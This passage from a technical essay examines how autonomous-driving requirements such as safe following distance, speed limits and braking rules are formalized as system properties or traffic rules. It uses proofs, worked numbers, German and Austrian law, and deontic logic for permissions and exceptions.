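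To calculate the free space, the Runtime translates each limit on speed into a limit on position:

- "The braking distance is at most the distance to a point x" becomes "the free space ends at x or earlier". Point x may be a stop sign, a merge or the vehicle ahead.
- "The speed is at most V" becomes "the free space ends at most B(V) ahead of the vehicle". A vehicle that can always stop within B(V) cannot be going faster than V.
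- "Be slow enough for the limit V that starts at x" becomes "the free space ends at most B(V) beyond x".

It then chooses the nearest of the positions given by all the rules that apply to the vehicle at that moment. As an extra precaution, the free space may not extend past the end of a stretch of road in a single cycle, because the end may be a merge where the Runtime must first decide which vehicle may go.

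Safety depends on two promises. The vehicle promises that if it can stop within its free space at the start of a cycle, it will still be able to at the end. If it travels a distance δ and finishes at speed v′, then

δ + B(v′) ≤ f

The Runtime promises that if the vehicles have kept to their free spaces and these do not overlap or meet inside a junction, the new ones will not do so either. It also promises never to take back space it has given, so the new free space f′ is at least what remains of the old one:

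f′ ≥ f − δ

Together the two inequalities give B(v′) ≤ f − δ ≤ f′, so the vehicle can again stop within its free space at the start of the next cycle, and the argument repeats. If all vehicles start in this condition, each can always stop on a stretch of road that no other vehicle may enter, so they never collide. The proof holds for any number of vehicles and any method of choosing speeds that keeps the promise.

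The translation also suggests why safe distance had to be included in the traffic rules. The Runtime uses only these rules to determine where free space must end, so without a rule about the vehicle ahead, it could provide a stretch of road with another car on it as free space.

### A worked example

A car travelling at v = 20 m/s that can brake at b = 5 m/s² has a braking distance of B(v) = v²/(2b) = 400/10 = 40 metres. The current speed limit is 25 m/s, and a 10 m/s zone begins 35 metres ahead. The zone contains a stationary car at 55 metres and ends at a stop sign at 60 metres.

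| Requirement | Calculation | Free space ends at |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from the car ahead | Position of the car | 55 m |
| Be able to stop at the sign | Position of the sign | 60 m |
| Keep to the current limit of 25 m/s | B(25) = 625/10 | 62.5 m |
| Slow down for the 10 m/s zone | 35 + B(10) = 35 + 10 | 45 m |

(Strictly, the stop sign rule applies only once the car is on the same stretch of road as the sign. Until then the 60 metres come from the precaution about the end of a stretch.)

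The nearest position is 45 metres away, so the free space is 45 metres. The car needs 40 metres to stop, so it is within its limit by 5 metres. A direct calculation gives the same margin. Slowing from 20 to 10 m/s takes 40 − 10 = 30 metres, and the zone is 35 metres away, so 5 metres are left before the driver has to brake.

In each cycle, the controller in the paper chooses between full acceleration, constant speed and full braking, and takes the fastest option that still lets the car stop within the distance left. Suppose a cycle lasts 0.2 seconds, full acceleration is 2.5 m/s² and 45 metres are left. If the car accelerated, it would travel 4.05 metres and then need 42.0 metres to stop, which is more than 45 in total. At constant speed it travels 4 metres and then needs 40, so the controller chooses constant speed. In the next cycle only 41 metres are left, which is too short for another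 cycle at constant speed, so the car brakes and enters the zone at about 9.5 m/s.

From there the free space extends 10 metres ahead, the braking distance at the zone's speed limit, and moves with the car. Ten metres into the zone, the stationary car becomes the nearest bound, and the stop sign limits the free space only if that car drives off. The controller handles all these changes without information about which rule caused them, because it receives only the length of the free space.

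### Where the proof stops

Bozga and Sifakis leave traffic lights out of the proof, noting that the rule needs further assumptions about how lights work and how crossing vehicles behave. We can infer the difficulty from the 2022 model, in which a light is either red or green. Suppose a car receives free space through a junction on green and the light then changes. The Runtime guarantees that it will not take space back, so the car may continue. The crossing road now has a green light, and no listed rule prevents the Runtime from giving a car on that road space in the same junction.

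*Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) adds a yellow phase and a phase in which every light at the junction is red. A car may go through a green light if the junction is clear and the car would reach the light within the duration of yellow and leave the junction within the combined durations of yellow and all-red. If yellow lasts three seconds and all-red lasts two, a car doing a steady 15 m/s that is 40 metres from the light, with a further 20 metres to cross, would reach the light in 2.7 seconds and clear the junction in 4, so it may go. From 60 metres away, it would take 4 seconds to reach the light, so it has to be ready to stop. Human drivers can check whether the light is red, but they usually don't know these durations, so they can't check the condition that guarantees they will never pass it on red.

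The proof also requires every stretch of road on the map that leads to a junction or a merge to be long enough for a vehicle to stop from the speed limit. At 25 m/s and a braking rate of 5 m/s², that distance is 62.5 metres. A road that leads to a lower speed limit must be long enough for a vehicle to slow to that limit. In the example, the road before the 10 m/s zone must be at least 62.5 − 10 = 52.5 metres long. Real roads sometimes have a stop sign shortly after a bend or a turning, and an engineer would have to lower the speed limit there in the model for the proof to apply.

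The proof assumes that the braking function is correct. On a slippery road where the car in the example can brake at only 4 m/s², it will enter the zone at about 11 m/s even if it brakes fully from the start. The proof also covers only vehicles that meet their guarantee, and it treats free space as a length along a route. Bozga and Sifakis outline an extension to strips of road with a width, which overtaking would need. Their 2024 paper removes the Runtime and lets each vehicle work out its own free space from what it can see, on the principle that each vehicle is responsible for the space the traffic rules assign to it.

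Avoiding collisions is also not quite the same as obeying every rule as written. The paper's general guarantee that the original rules hold covers only formulas that place upper limits on speed. "The other car cannot stop" places a lower limit on that car's speed, and the Runtime cannot infer it from free space, since a car with plenty of room may be moving slowly. The paper still proves that cars do not collide at a merge, using a separate argument about which car receives the space beyond the merge.

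Finally, a safe system can still get stuck. Cars in a roundabout may block each other while everyone else waits to enter, even though no one has violated a rule. To prevent this, the Runtime must limit the number of vehicles on every loop of the map. For example, it takes twelve cars to block a loop with four junctions joined by four stretches that hold two cars each, so the Runtime must allow at most eleven. Even then, the paper proves only that some vehicle is always moving, so a particular driver could in principle wait forever.

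### One constraint for both kinds of requirement

After translation, the safe distance, the stop sign, priority at a junction and the speed limit all require a vehicle to keep B(v) ≤ f. The centrifugal bound could be translated the same way, as could any other requirement that amounts to an upper limit on one vehicle's speed, whichever category it came from. For example, the 1,500 kg car that may take a 50-metre curve at no more than 12.2 m/s would receive a free space of at most B(12.2) = 15 metres while on the curve. The distinction between system properties and traffic rules therefore makes no difference to the engineer who builds the controller. One proof about the controller covers all these requirements, and a new rule of this kind changes only the Runtime's calculation.

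The common constraint is not especially technical either. Rule 126 of The Highway Code tells drivers to choose a speed at which they can stop well within the distance they can see to be clear. This is B(v) ≤ f, where the free space f is the visible clear road. The 2021 definition would count this requirement about speed and braking distance as a system property, but it is also an ordinary rule for human drivers.

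Translation loses information. In the worked example, a car that cannot stop within 45 metres will commit a speeding offence by entering the zone too fast, while one that cannot stop within 55 metres may hit the car ahead. The controller treats both as distances, so anyone who wants to know what went wrong has to return to the original rules. Requirements that are not upper limits on speed, such as signalling before a turn, entering on green and braking gently enough for passengers, do not translate at all.

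The distinction remains only as a difference between the two sides of the inequality. B(v) describes the vehicle and the road surface, while f describes the traffic, the signs and who has priority. (Speed limits blur this a little, because the Runtime uses the braking function to turn them into distances.) But a requirement needs both sides. Keeping a safe distance depends on the braking distance and the position of the car ahead, and stopping at a sign depends on the braking distance and the position of the sign. The requirements therefore still can't be divided into system properties and traffic rules by separating information about physics from information about traffic.

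## Following distance, braking and speed as both property and rule

If we cannot tell from a requirement's content whether it is a system property or a traffic rule, perhaps we can tell from its origin. A traffic rule would then be a requirement set by law, and a system property one that follows from physics or sound engineering. An engineer could classify a requirement by checking whether it is in the road traffic code. Priority from the right would be a traffic rule because legislators chose the right and could have chosen the left. The bound on centrifugal force would be a system property because legislators cannot change how well tyres grip.

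However, the standard examples of system properties are also legal requirements. Section 4(1) of the German code, as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, requires a safe following distance, as does Article 13(5) of the Vienna Convention. The next sentence of section 4(1) forbids drivers with others behind them from braking hard without a compelling reason. Section 3(1) requires drivers to go no faster than they can control the vehicle, which covers the bound on centrifugal force. Esterle and colleagues understand loss of control as the moment when the tyres can no longer supply the forces a manoeuvre needs, and they call keeping control "not only a rule but also a safety requirement". Stopping at a stop sign is also a legal duty, so the code covers all three system properties on the 2021 list.

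The law may only repeat what physics already requires. Tracing one duty from the statute to a finished formula helps show how much each contributes.

### From section 4(1) to a formula

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) based their rules for German motorways on the German traffic code, the Vienna Convention, court decisions, a legal commentary and consultations with lawyers. They combined the legal texts and rulings on each subject into a precise sentence in ordinary language, which lawyers can check before it is formalized. They then identified the predicates the sentence needs, such as "in the same lane", and joined these into a formula of metric temporal logic.

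The result includes five rules specific to motorways, on matters such as reversing and the emergency lane, and four general ones:

- R_G1: keep a safe distance from every vehicle ahead in the same lane.
- R_G2: do not brake abruptly without reason.
- R_G3: do not exceed the maximum speed.
- R_G4: do not drive so slowly that you impede traffic.

All four rules limit only distances, speeds and accelerations, so they fit Bozga and Sifakis's 2021 description of system properties. They also cite sections of the German code, and the paper calls them traffic rules. R_G1 and R_G2 come from the two sentences of section 4(1).

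In simplified notation, R_G1 is:

□ (a vehicle is ahead in the ego vehicle's lane ∧ it did not begin to cut in during the last 3 seconds → the gap is larger than d)

The safe distance d depends on the ego vehicle's speed v and the speed v₁ of the vehicle ahead:

d = v²/2b − v₁²/2b₁ + v·t

The ego vehicle can brake at rate b and the vehicle ahead at rate b₁, and t is the ego vehicle's reaction time. The first term is the ego vehicle's braking distance. The second is the distance the vehicle ahead covers while it brakes, and the third is how far the ego vehicle travels before its brakes act. Maierhofer and colleagues assume the vehicle ahead can brake harder. In their test they set b to 10 m/s², b₁ to 10.5 m/s² and t to 0.3 seconds.

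If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the distance is 45 − 42.9 + 9, or about 11 metres. The two braking distances nearly cancel, so most of the gap covers the reaction time. With a reaction time of one second, which suits a human driver better, the third term rises to 30 metres and the total to about 32. If the ego vehicle can also brake at only 6 m/s², the first term rises from 45 to 75 metres and the total to about 62. All three distances are based on the same sentence of the statute, but the largest is more than five times the smallest.

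When another vehicle cuts in and leaves too short a gap, R_G1 gives the ego vehicle three seconds from the start of the cut-in to restore the safe distance. Suppose a car moves in 5 metres ahead, with both cars at 30 m/s. If the ego vehicle brakes gently, at 2 m/s², the gap grows while the required distance shrinks, and with the paper's values the ego vehicle complies again after about 0.8 seconds. If the required distance is instead calculated for a one-second reaction time and ego braking of 6 m/s², the same gentle braking would take 3.9 seconds to restore it, so the driver would have to brake harder to meet the deadline.

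Maierhofer and colleagues list the three seconds among the parameters that a user can set. The figure does not appear in Section 4(1) or follow from the physics of braking. The 2021 formula for safe distance has no three-second clause, so any run in which another car cuts in too closely violates it. This is reasonable for describing danger, because the short gap is dangerous whoever caused it, and the three seconds matter only for judging the ego vehicle's conduct.

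### A machine-checked distance

The Vienna Convention describes the safe distance only by its purpose. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff (2016), in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned this description into a numerical distance and proved the result in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They assume that the ego vehicle and the vehicle ahead start braking at the same moment, each at a constant rate until it stops. They set the reaction time to zero, on the grounds that an automated vehicle reacts almost instantly.

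The proof distinguishes three cases by where the ego vehicle would come to rest:

- If it stops short of the point where the other vehicle's rear was when braking began, no collision can happen.
- If it could stop only at or beyond the point where the other vehicle's rear comes to rest, a collision is certain.
- If it would stop between those two points, the cars may still collide while both are moving.

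The last case is easy to overlook. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s and can brake at 10 m/s², while the car ahead is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². They need 45 and 50 metres to stop, respectively. The ego vehicle starts out 10 m/s faster and gains 10²/(2 × 6), or 8.3 metres, on the car ahead before their speeds are equal, so the smallest safe gap is 8.3 metres. With an initial gap of 5 metres, it hits that car after about 0.6 seconds, even though its calculated stopping point is 10 metres behind the other car's. Comparing only the stopping points would give a minimum gap of zero.

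The checker built on these cases is sound and complete, which means it reports a gap as safe exactly when the assumed motion leads to no collision. Maierhofer and colleagues can omit the last complication because it arises only when the ego vehicle brakes harder than the one ahead, and they assume it does not.

Isabelle can verify that the distance follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions are right. With zero reaction time and the braking rates from the 2020 paper, the proved safe distance at 30 m/s is 2.1 metres, about half the length of a car. If both cars instead brake equally hard from the same speed, any gap is safe, however small. Few people would accept either result as a reading of the Vienna Convention, although both follow from the definition.

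In the archived version of the proof, which has the same title, Rizaldi and Immler (2020) offer the definition both for use in law and as a specification for manufacturers. The mathematics can stay the same for both uses, so the inequality alone does not show whether a requirement is legal or technical in origin. That has to be established from other information.

### Numbers from statutes and courts

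For ordinary cars, section 4(1) states the duty and mostly leaves the numbers to engineers. But courts and legislators also set numbers, and these often differ from the formula's results.

JUSLINE's *§ 18 StVO 1960* (1960), an online copy of the Austrian statute, words the duty much like the German law and also gives no figure for following another car. Austrian courts have added one. According to JUSLINE's *RS UVS Vorarlberg 2007/05/30 1-840/06* (2007), a summary of a court decision, drivers must keep at least the distance they cover in about one second, calculated in metres as three-tenths of the speed in km/h. The driver in that case kept 4 metres at 100 km/h, when the rule required about 30.

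In Germany, the penalties for following too closely specify numerical distances. Haufe's *A. Sicherheitsabstand*, a text for legal practitioners, gives the scale for speeds above 100 km/h, which is based on half the speedometer reading, taken in metres. A driver whose gap is less than three-tenths of that distance is normally banned from driving for one month. The ban is two months below two-tenths and three months below one-tenth. At 108 km/h, half the reading is 54 metres, so the bans begin below 16.2 metres.

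| Basis | Distance at 30 m/s (108 km/h) |
|---|---|
| Proved formula, zero reaction time | 2.1 m |
| R_G1 with the values of the 2020 test | 11.1 m |
| German driving bans begin below | 16.2 m |
| R_G1 with a one-second reaction time | 32.1 m |
| Austrian minimum | 32.4 m |
| R_G1 with one second and ego braking at 6 m/s² | 62.1 m |

A driver who keeps 12 metres at this speed satisfies R_G1 as tested but would normally face a one-month ban. The penalty scale was presumably set with human reaction times in mind. An automated car that actually reacts in 0.3 seconds might be able to stop, as section 4(1) requires, from a distance at which a human driver would be banned. It is unclear how a German court would treat that defence.

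The difference is larger for lorries. Section 4(3) requires lorries of more than 3.5 tonnes to keep at least 50 metres from the vehicle ahead when they drive faster than 50 km/h on a motorway. At 80 km/h, the formula with the 2020 values gives a distance of less than 8 metres. Even with a one-second reaction time and braking at 6 m/s², it gives only 40 metres. R_G1 cites only section 4(1), so a lorry could satisfy R_G1 in every state and still break section 4(3) for the whole journey.

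Section 4(2) requires some drivers to keep a following distance that helps faster traffic overtake and has little to do with stopping. Outside built-up areas, drivers of combinations longer than 7 metres, and of vehicles with a special speed limit, must generally leave enough room for an overtaking vehicle to pull in. This rule constrains the same quantity as R_G1 but cannot be derived from braking.

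### Braking and accelerating

Engineers often limit braking with a fixed bound. The controller in Bozga and Sifakis's 2022 illustration, for example, never brakes at more than 3.4 m/s². Under R_G2, the limit instead depends on the traffic ahead. With no vehicle ahead, the ego vehicle may brake at up to 2 m/s². When it follows another vehicle at a safe distance, it may brake up to 2 m/s² harder than that vehicle. If the gap is too short, R_G2 sets no limit.

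| Situation | Is braking at 4 m/s² allowed under R_G2? |
|---|---|
| Empty road | No |
| Safe gap, car ahead at steady speed | No, it exceeds the other car's braking by 4 m/s² |
| Safe gap, car ahead braking at 3 m/s² | Yes, it exceeds the other car's braking by only 1 m/s² |
| Gap already too short | Yes |

A fixed bound of 3.4 m/s² forbids this braking in all four situations, including the last, where the driver needs it most, while a fixed bound of 5 m/s² allows it in all four. Only the conditional rule distinguishes braking for a good reason from braking without one, which is the purpose of the second sentence of section 4(1).

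R_G2 also differs from the statute in scope. Section 4(1) addresses a driver who has someone behind, because hard braking endangers that person. R_G2 contains no predicate for a following vehicle, so braking at 4 m/s² on an empty road violates R_G2 but not this part of section 4(1). In that case, R_G2 works much like a comfort limit that an engineer might set without consulting the law. Maierhofer and colleagues also cite Article 17(1) of the Vienna Convention for the rule, which may explain its wider scope.

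(The printed definition of unnecessary braking also contains a slip. It connects "the vehicle is slowing down" to the remaining conditions with "implies" where "and" seems to be meant. Read literally, it would count every vehicle that is not slowing down as braking unnecessarily. The paper's prose is clear, and its test results show that the researchers did not evaluate the rule that way.)

Acceleration limits also appear as both system properties and traffic rules. The 2022 controller never accelerates at more than 2.5 m/s², whatever the traffic. Section 5(6) of the German code forbids drivers to speed up while someone is overtaking them. As with braking, the law sets no threshold, so Esterle and colleagues had to choose one when they formalised this duty. They counted any acceleration above 0.5 m/s² as speeding up.

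### Four speed limits in one rule

R_G3 looks like the plainest traffic rule of the four, but it combines four separate limits.

| Limit | What determines it | Value in the 2020 test |
|---|---|---|
| Posted limit | The sign for the lane | As posted |
| Field of view | The ability to stop within the visible road | 50 m/s |
| Vehicle type | The legal maximum for the class of vehicle | 22.2 m/s for lorries |
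| Comfortable reaction | The ability to slow for a new limit without abrupt braking | 50 m/s |

The posted limit and the limit for the vehicle type exist because an authority set them. The authority may have considered braking distances, but a driver must obey the posted limit even if the car could safely go faster.

The speed limit set by the field of view follows from physics, as the safe distance does. Section 3(1) also makes it law by requiring drivers to be able to stop within the stretch of road they can see. On roads so narrow that oncoming vehicles would be in danger, drivers must be able to stop within half that stretch, because two drivers who meet head-on share the visible road and each needs room to stop.

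Section 3(1) also sets a fixed limit that drivers can remember and apply without calculating a braking distance. If fog, snow or rain reduces visibility to less than 50 metres, nobody may drive faster than 50 km/h. A driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 5 m/s² could stop within 50 metres from about 64 km/h, so just below 50 metres of visibility the fixed limit is stricter than the duty to stop within the visible road. The same driver needs 33 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so below 33 metres of visibility that duty requires a lower speed.

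Of the limits on the car's speed, the one for comfortable reaction owes most to engineering, because engineers decided that braking harder than 2 m/s² counts as abrupt. If a car can see 200 metres ahead and a limit of 80 km/h begins there, it can slow down in time at 2 m/s² only if it is travelling at no more than about 36 m/s (130 km/h). On a motorway without a posted limit, a faster car would have to brake abruptly to slow down as the next sign requires.

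R_G4 formalizes Section 3(2), which forbids motor vehicles to go so slowly that they impede traffic, unless there is a good reason. In the formula, a vehicle without a slow vehicle ahead must be less than 15 m/s below the speed it could reasonably drive. Where no limit is posted, Maierhofer and colleagues take 36.7 m/s as the suggested speed for a car, so its minimum is about 21.7 m/s (78 km/h). R_G4 is a system property by vocabulary, because it constrains only speed. But the minimum is needed only because other people want to use the same road, since a car doesn't need one to stay on the road or to avoid what is in front of it.

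### What 2,500 recorded vehicles did

Maierhofer and colleagues tested their rules on highD, a collection of drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. They checked more than 2,500 vehicles, each for several seconds.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| R_G1, safe distance | 62.92% |
| R_G2, no unnecessary braking | 94.93% |
| R_G3, maximum speed | 77.92% |
| R_G4, traffic flow | 99.79% |
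| All evaluated rules | 36.56% |

Compliance with the motorway rules was between 99.17% and 100%, partly because situations such as reversing or forming an emergency lane did not occur. The evaluation omits one rule, on vehicles joining from an access ramp, because the recordings contain no ramps.

These are human drivers, so the figures do not show how well automated vehicles follow the rules. They also depend on the parameters. The safe distance in the test assumes a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which is generous to people who need about a second, and more than a third of the vehicles still failed to keep it. With the one-second value, the share could only have been larger. Esterle and colleagues used one second for merging traffic and found drivers too close for about 8% of the time in a German recording and 4% in a Chinese one. They note that this is far more than Rizaldi and colleagues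 had found in 2016, and attribute the difference to the reaction time. (A share of time and a share of vehicles are not comparable, since a vehicle that is too close for one second counts as a violator in highD.)

The speed limits for field of view and comfortable reaction were both set to 50 m/s (180 km/h), which few vehicles reach, so nearly all violations of R_G3 must concern posted limits or the limit for lorries. The 77.92% for speed therefore in effect measures compliance with legal speed limits. The table also presents the 62.92% for safe distance as compliance with traffic rules, although that figure depends on values chosen by engineers.

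The figures also suggest that tailgaters and speeders are mostly different drivers. If violations of the different rules were independent, about 46% of the vehicles would have obeyed all of them. Only 36.56% did, which is close to the lowest share possible given the compliance rates for the individual rules, so at most about 2% of the vehicles broke more than one rule. A likely reason is that a driver close behind another car cannot go much faster than that car, while a driver who speeds usually has free road ahead.

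### Safety rules and traffic rules in recent work

Recent papers still give the same requirements different names. *SanDRA* (2025), which checks a language model's driving decisions, reuses R_G1, lists it under "formalized traffic rules" and quotes section 4(1) beside it. It checks for compliance with these rules separately from collisions, and the two checks can give different results.

In one test, the ego vehicle approaches a junction with traffic lights at 7.7 m/s. The language model, instructed to drive faster, proposes three manoeuvres in order of preference. The first two, both changes to the right lane, would lead to a collision. The third, slowing down in the current lane, passes the collision check but fails the rule check. The ego vehicle is moving too fast to restore the safe distance by braking smoothly, so it can satisfy R_G1 only by violating R_G2. *SanDRA* then falls back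 on an emergency plan and brings the vehicle to a standstill.

The simulated motorway tests show the same difference between avoiding collisions and keeping a safe distance, on a larger scale. When *SanDRA* allowed for every possible movement of the surrounding vehicles, the ego vehicle had no collisions in any of three traffic settings, whether or not it also checked the traffic rules. Without the rules, it kept the safe distance in an average of 25.0, 21.4 and 19.6 of 30 time steps. With them, the averages rose to 28.4, 27.7 and 27.6, but the average distance travelled fell from 114, 89 and 86 metres to 86, 70 and 72. Most runs began with the ego vehicle already too close to the car ahead, so it had to brake hard at the start to follow the rule.

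In these tests, a vehicle can drive closer than the safe distance for some time without colliding, so keeping a safe distance requires a margin beyond avoiding collisions. This gives some support to calling the requirement a traffic rule, even though its formula contains only speeds, braking rates and a reaction time.

Labzhaniia and colleagues, who count a minimum time gap among their "safety rules", cite the work of Maierhofer and colleagues as research on traffic laws, so a following distance falls under both headings within one paper. Their rule that the ego vehicle must stay more than two seconds from a collision is a different requirement from R_G1, and neither implies the other:

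- Two cars drive at a steady 30 m/s with 1 metre between them. They will never collide if both carry on, so the two-second rule is satisfied, while R_G1 demands 11 metres.
- A car rolls at 5 m/s towards a stationary car 5 metres ahead. It is one second from a collision and violates the two-second rule, while R_G1 demands only 2.75 metres.

The first example would also be a serious offence in Germany and Austria. A requirement called a safety rule can be less strict than the law.

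Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, combine both vocabularies and write of "traffic-safety rules". Their guard is a program that sits between a trained driving model and the car's controls, and replaces unsafe commands with the nearest safe ones. It has five rules, each of which comes down to one limit on throttle and brake or on steering:

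- Stay able to stop before any obstacle on the planned path. (The margin follows Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a 2017 model of safe distances.)
- Keep to the speed limit.
- Stop at a red light.
- Yield to pedestrians.
- Steer less sharply at higher speed, so that the tyres keep their grip.

Under the 2021 categories, the first and last are system properties, while the red light and pedestrian priority are traffic rules. The guard treats them all alike and uses the most restrictive limit when several apply. The paper describes the result as a driver that obeys "what physics and traffic law require" and does not separate the two.

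It also states that each rule derives from an established model of safety or vehicle dynamics. This is accurate for the obstacle and the steering limit, but only partly true for the red light. Physics determines the highest speed from which the car can stop at a given line, but the requirement to stop on red does not derive from a model of vehicle dynamics.

Tests in a driving simulator show the effect of leaving out a requirement like R_G4. On unfamiliar scenes, the guard raised the share of routes the model completed cleanly from 70.7% to 81.3% and cut pedestrian collisions from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%. But infractions for driving too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%. All the speed rules are upper limits, so the guard can slow the car down but does not require it to keep up with traffic, a requirement that does not follow from physics.

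### Property by content, rule by authority

None of this is a problem if "system property" describes a requirement's content and "traffic rule" describes its authority, since one requirement can then be both. The content is what the requirement constrains, such as a distance or a force. The authority is whoever can demand compliance and punish violations. A safe distance then has the content of a system property and the authority of a traffic rule. A comfort limit on acceleration has similar content but usually no legal authority, while priority from the right has legal authority and constrains the order in which cars move.

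Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) start from a similar contrast in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*. The behaviour of an automated vehicle is given as positions, speeds and accelerations, whereas traffic rules use vague concepts such as "maintaining safe distance". They connect the two by first codifying the rule and then concretizing each predicate in a verified way. In these terms, the duty in section 4(1) is the traffic rule, and the inequality for the gap is the system property that interprets it.

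This reply seems right, and it explains why authors can file the same requirement under different headings without disagreeing. *SanDRA* names the safe distance after its authority, and Bozga and Sifakis named it after its content in 2021. However, content and authority are two descriptions of one requirement, so they cannot serve as two headings in a list where each requirement appears once, which is what the origin criterion was supposed to produce.

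The statute's authority does not pass automatically to the formula. A police officer can enforce section 4(1) but not R_G1, and the two differ whenever a court prefers other numbers. The formula can also change without legislation. *SanDRA* keeps the name R_G1 and the reference to section 4(1), but raises the reaction time to 0.4 seconds and lowers the ego vehicle's braking rate to 6 m/s². If the car ahead still brakes at 10.5 m/s², the required distance at 30 m/s becomes about 44 metres, four times the 2020 value.

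Some numbers are themselves set by law. An engineer who finds that a new lorry can stop within 30 metres may shorten the distance in R_G1, but must still program the lorry to keep 50 metres on a German motorway. People who maintain a specification should therefore find it more useful to record the origin of each number than of each requirement. In the safe-distance formula, the braking rates should change with the tyres and the weather, and the reaction time should change with the vehicle's computer. The 50 metres can change only when the law does, while the three seconds after a cut-in can change when engineers or lawyers find a fairer value.

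## Permissions, obligations and exceptions in traffic rules

Legislators write traffic codes as instructions that oblige drivers to stop on red, forbid them to cross a solid line, and permit them to turn right at a green arrow. Many of these instructions contain "unless", "as a rule" or "safely". The formula that bounds the centrifugal force contains no such terms and is true of some runs and false of others. Traffic rules may therefore differ from system properties in logical form. A traffic rule would need a logic of duty, permission and exception, while a system property would need only a logic that describes runs.

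Researchers rarely state this argument, but they do choose between such logics. The argument works only if ordinary temporal logic cannot express permissions and exceptions, and if system properties contain neither.

### When "can" becomes "eventually"

A driver who arrives at an all-way stop and finds no other vehicles there "can proceed", according to the English sentence that Bozga and Sifakis quote. Their 2021 formula for it is, slightly simplified:

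□ (c at an entrance with a stop sign ∧ no other vehicle in the junction → ◇ c in the junction)

The sentence allows the driver to go or stay, but the formula requires the car to go at some point. A driver who never goes violates the formula, even if nobody else wants to use the road.

The formula for green lights has the same effect. In the 2021 model, vehicles keep to a fixed itinerary, but real drivers can change their route. Suppose a driver heads for a green light but pulls into a driveway 20 metres before it and stays there. If the formula applies from 30 metres, it is false, although she has broken no rule. In *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Manas and Paschke extend an operator without a time limit to the end of the recording, so a driver also violates the formula if the recording stops while she is still waiting.

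The formulas have some justification, because waiting at an empty junction is not always lawful. In *On Making Autonomous Vehicles Respect Traffic Law*, a study of Dutch traffic law, Prakken (2017) quotes a general ban on behaviour that endangers or impedes traffic. A driver who dawdles at the line with a queue behind her probably breaks it. But the duty to move off applies only when other people want to get past, a condition the 2021 formula omits, and an engineer would have to set a deadline for it.

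Formulas with "until" have a similar problem, as in the earlier case of the car that breaks down at the line. British drivers at a stop sign must wait for a safe gap before moving off. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* expresses this rule as a temporal formula, but a driver who never gets a safe gap violates the formula.

### Duty, permission and choice

Deontic logic, which *An Algebraic Approach for Action Based Default Reasoning* traces to von Wright, adds operators for obligation (O), prohibition (F) and permission (P) to ordinary statements. *Validation of Autonomous Vehicle Overtaking under Queensland Road Rules*, by Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, uses the standard relations between these operators. If E stands for "the car enters the junction", then F E means the same as O ¬E (a duty not to enter), and P E means the same as ¬O ¬E (no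 such duty).

E by itself is a statement of fact. It can be true together with F E, in which case the car has entered although it must not. The operators give different results for the same behaviour at the line:

| Situation | Norm | The car enters | The car stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | F E | Violation | Compliance |
| Empty all-way stop | P E and P ¬E | Compliance | Compliance |
| Police officer waves the car on | O E | Compliance | Violation |

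The 2021 formula for the empty junction treats the driver as if an officer had waved her on.

The empty junction needs two permissions because P E alone does not express a choice. P E also holds when the officer waves the driver in, since a driver who must enter may enter. In *Driving Decision Making of Autonomous Vehicle According to Queensland Overtaking Traffic Rules*, Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues (2023) describe permission in prose as the absence of both obligation and prohibition, which is a free choice. However, their formal definition requires only the absence of prohibition.

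Nothing the driver does at the empty junction is a violation, so a monitor has nothing to check there. An engineer working in temporal logic can therefore leave the permission out, and anything the formulas don't forbid is then allowed. Bozga and Sifakis did this in 2022, when they dropped every rule that makes cars move.

A permission to enter can be safely left out only if the other formulas do not together rule out entry. An engineer can check this by looking for two runs that satisfy every formula, one in which the car enters and one in which it stays. If either run does not exist, the car no longer has a choice. The argument from logical form is correct only in that a permission concerns the whole set of acceptable runs, so no formula about a single run can state it.

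An automaton, a diagram of states with transitions between them, expresses permission more directly. In *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification of Timed Automata*, Alves and Schwammberger (2022) allow the transition into the junction only when there is no potential collision, no pedestrian ahead and a large enough gap. The car may take the transition when these conditions hold, but only a separate time limit can force it to.

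Permissions matter more once someone appears to have broken a rule. *Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) expresses British junction rules in Logical English, a restricted English that a computer can turn into a logic program. In these rules, "can" means "has the permission to". In the paper's simulation, a roadside monitor records every vehicle that moves at a red light as a potential violator. A second program, the validator, then checks whether the vehicle had permission. An ordinary car's violation is punishable because it had no permission, while an ambulance's violation counts as "mitigated" and carries no penalty because it did.

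Sartor and colleagues point out that The Highway Code marks legal duties with "MUST" and uses "should" or "take extra care" for much of the rest. Such sentences are stronger than permissions but weaker than obligations. The 2021 definition of traffic rules includes advice on sensible driving, and the three deontic operators cannot express such advice any better than temporal logic can.

### An overtaking rule with an exception

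Rule 140 of the Queensland road rules forbids drivers to overtake unless they have a clear view of approaching traffic and can overtake safely. Bhuiyan and colleagues encode it in defeasible deontic logic, in which a rule's conclusion stands only as long as no stronger rule defeats it:

- r140: ⇒ F overtake
- r140exc: clear view ∧ can overtake safely ⇒ P overtake
- r140exc ≫ r140

The first line has no condition, so overtaking is forbidden by default. The second permits it under two conditions, and the third gives the specific rule priority over the default.

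| What the system knows | Rules that apply | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Clear view, safe to overtake | Both, and the exception wins | Permitted |
| Clear view, not safe to overtake | r140 | Forbidden |
| No clear view | r140 | Forbidden |
| Nothing about the view | r140 | Forbidden |

Without the third line, a driver with a clear view and a safe opportunity would face one rule that forbids overtaking and one that permits it. Defeasible logic yields neither conclusion in such cases.

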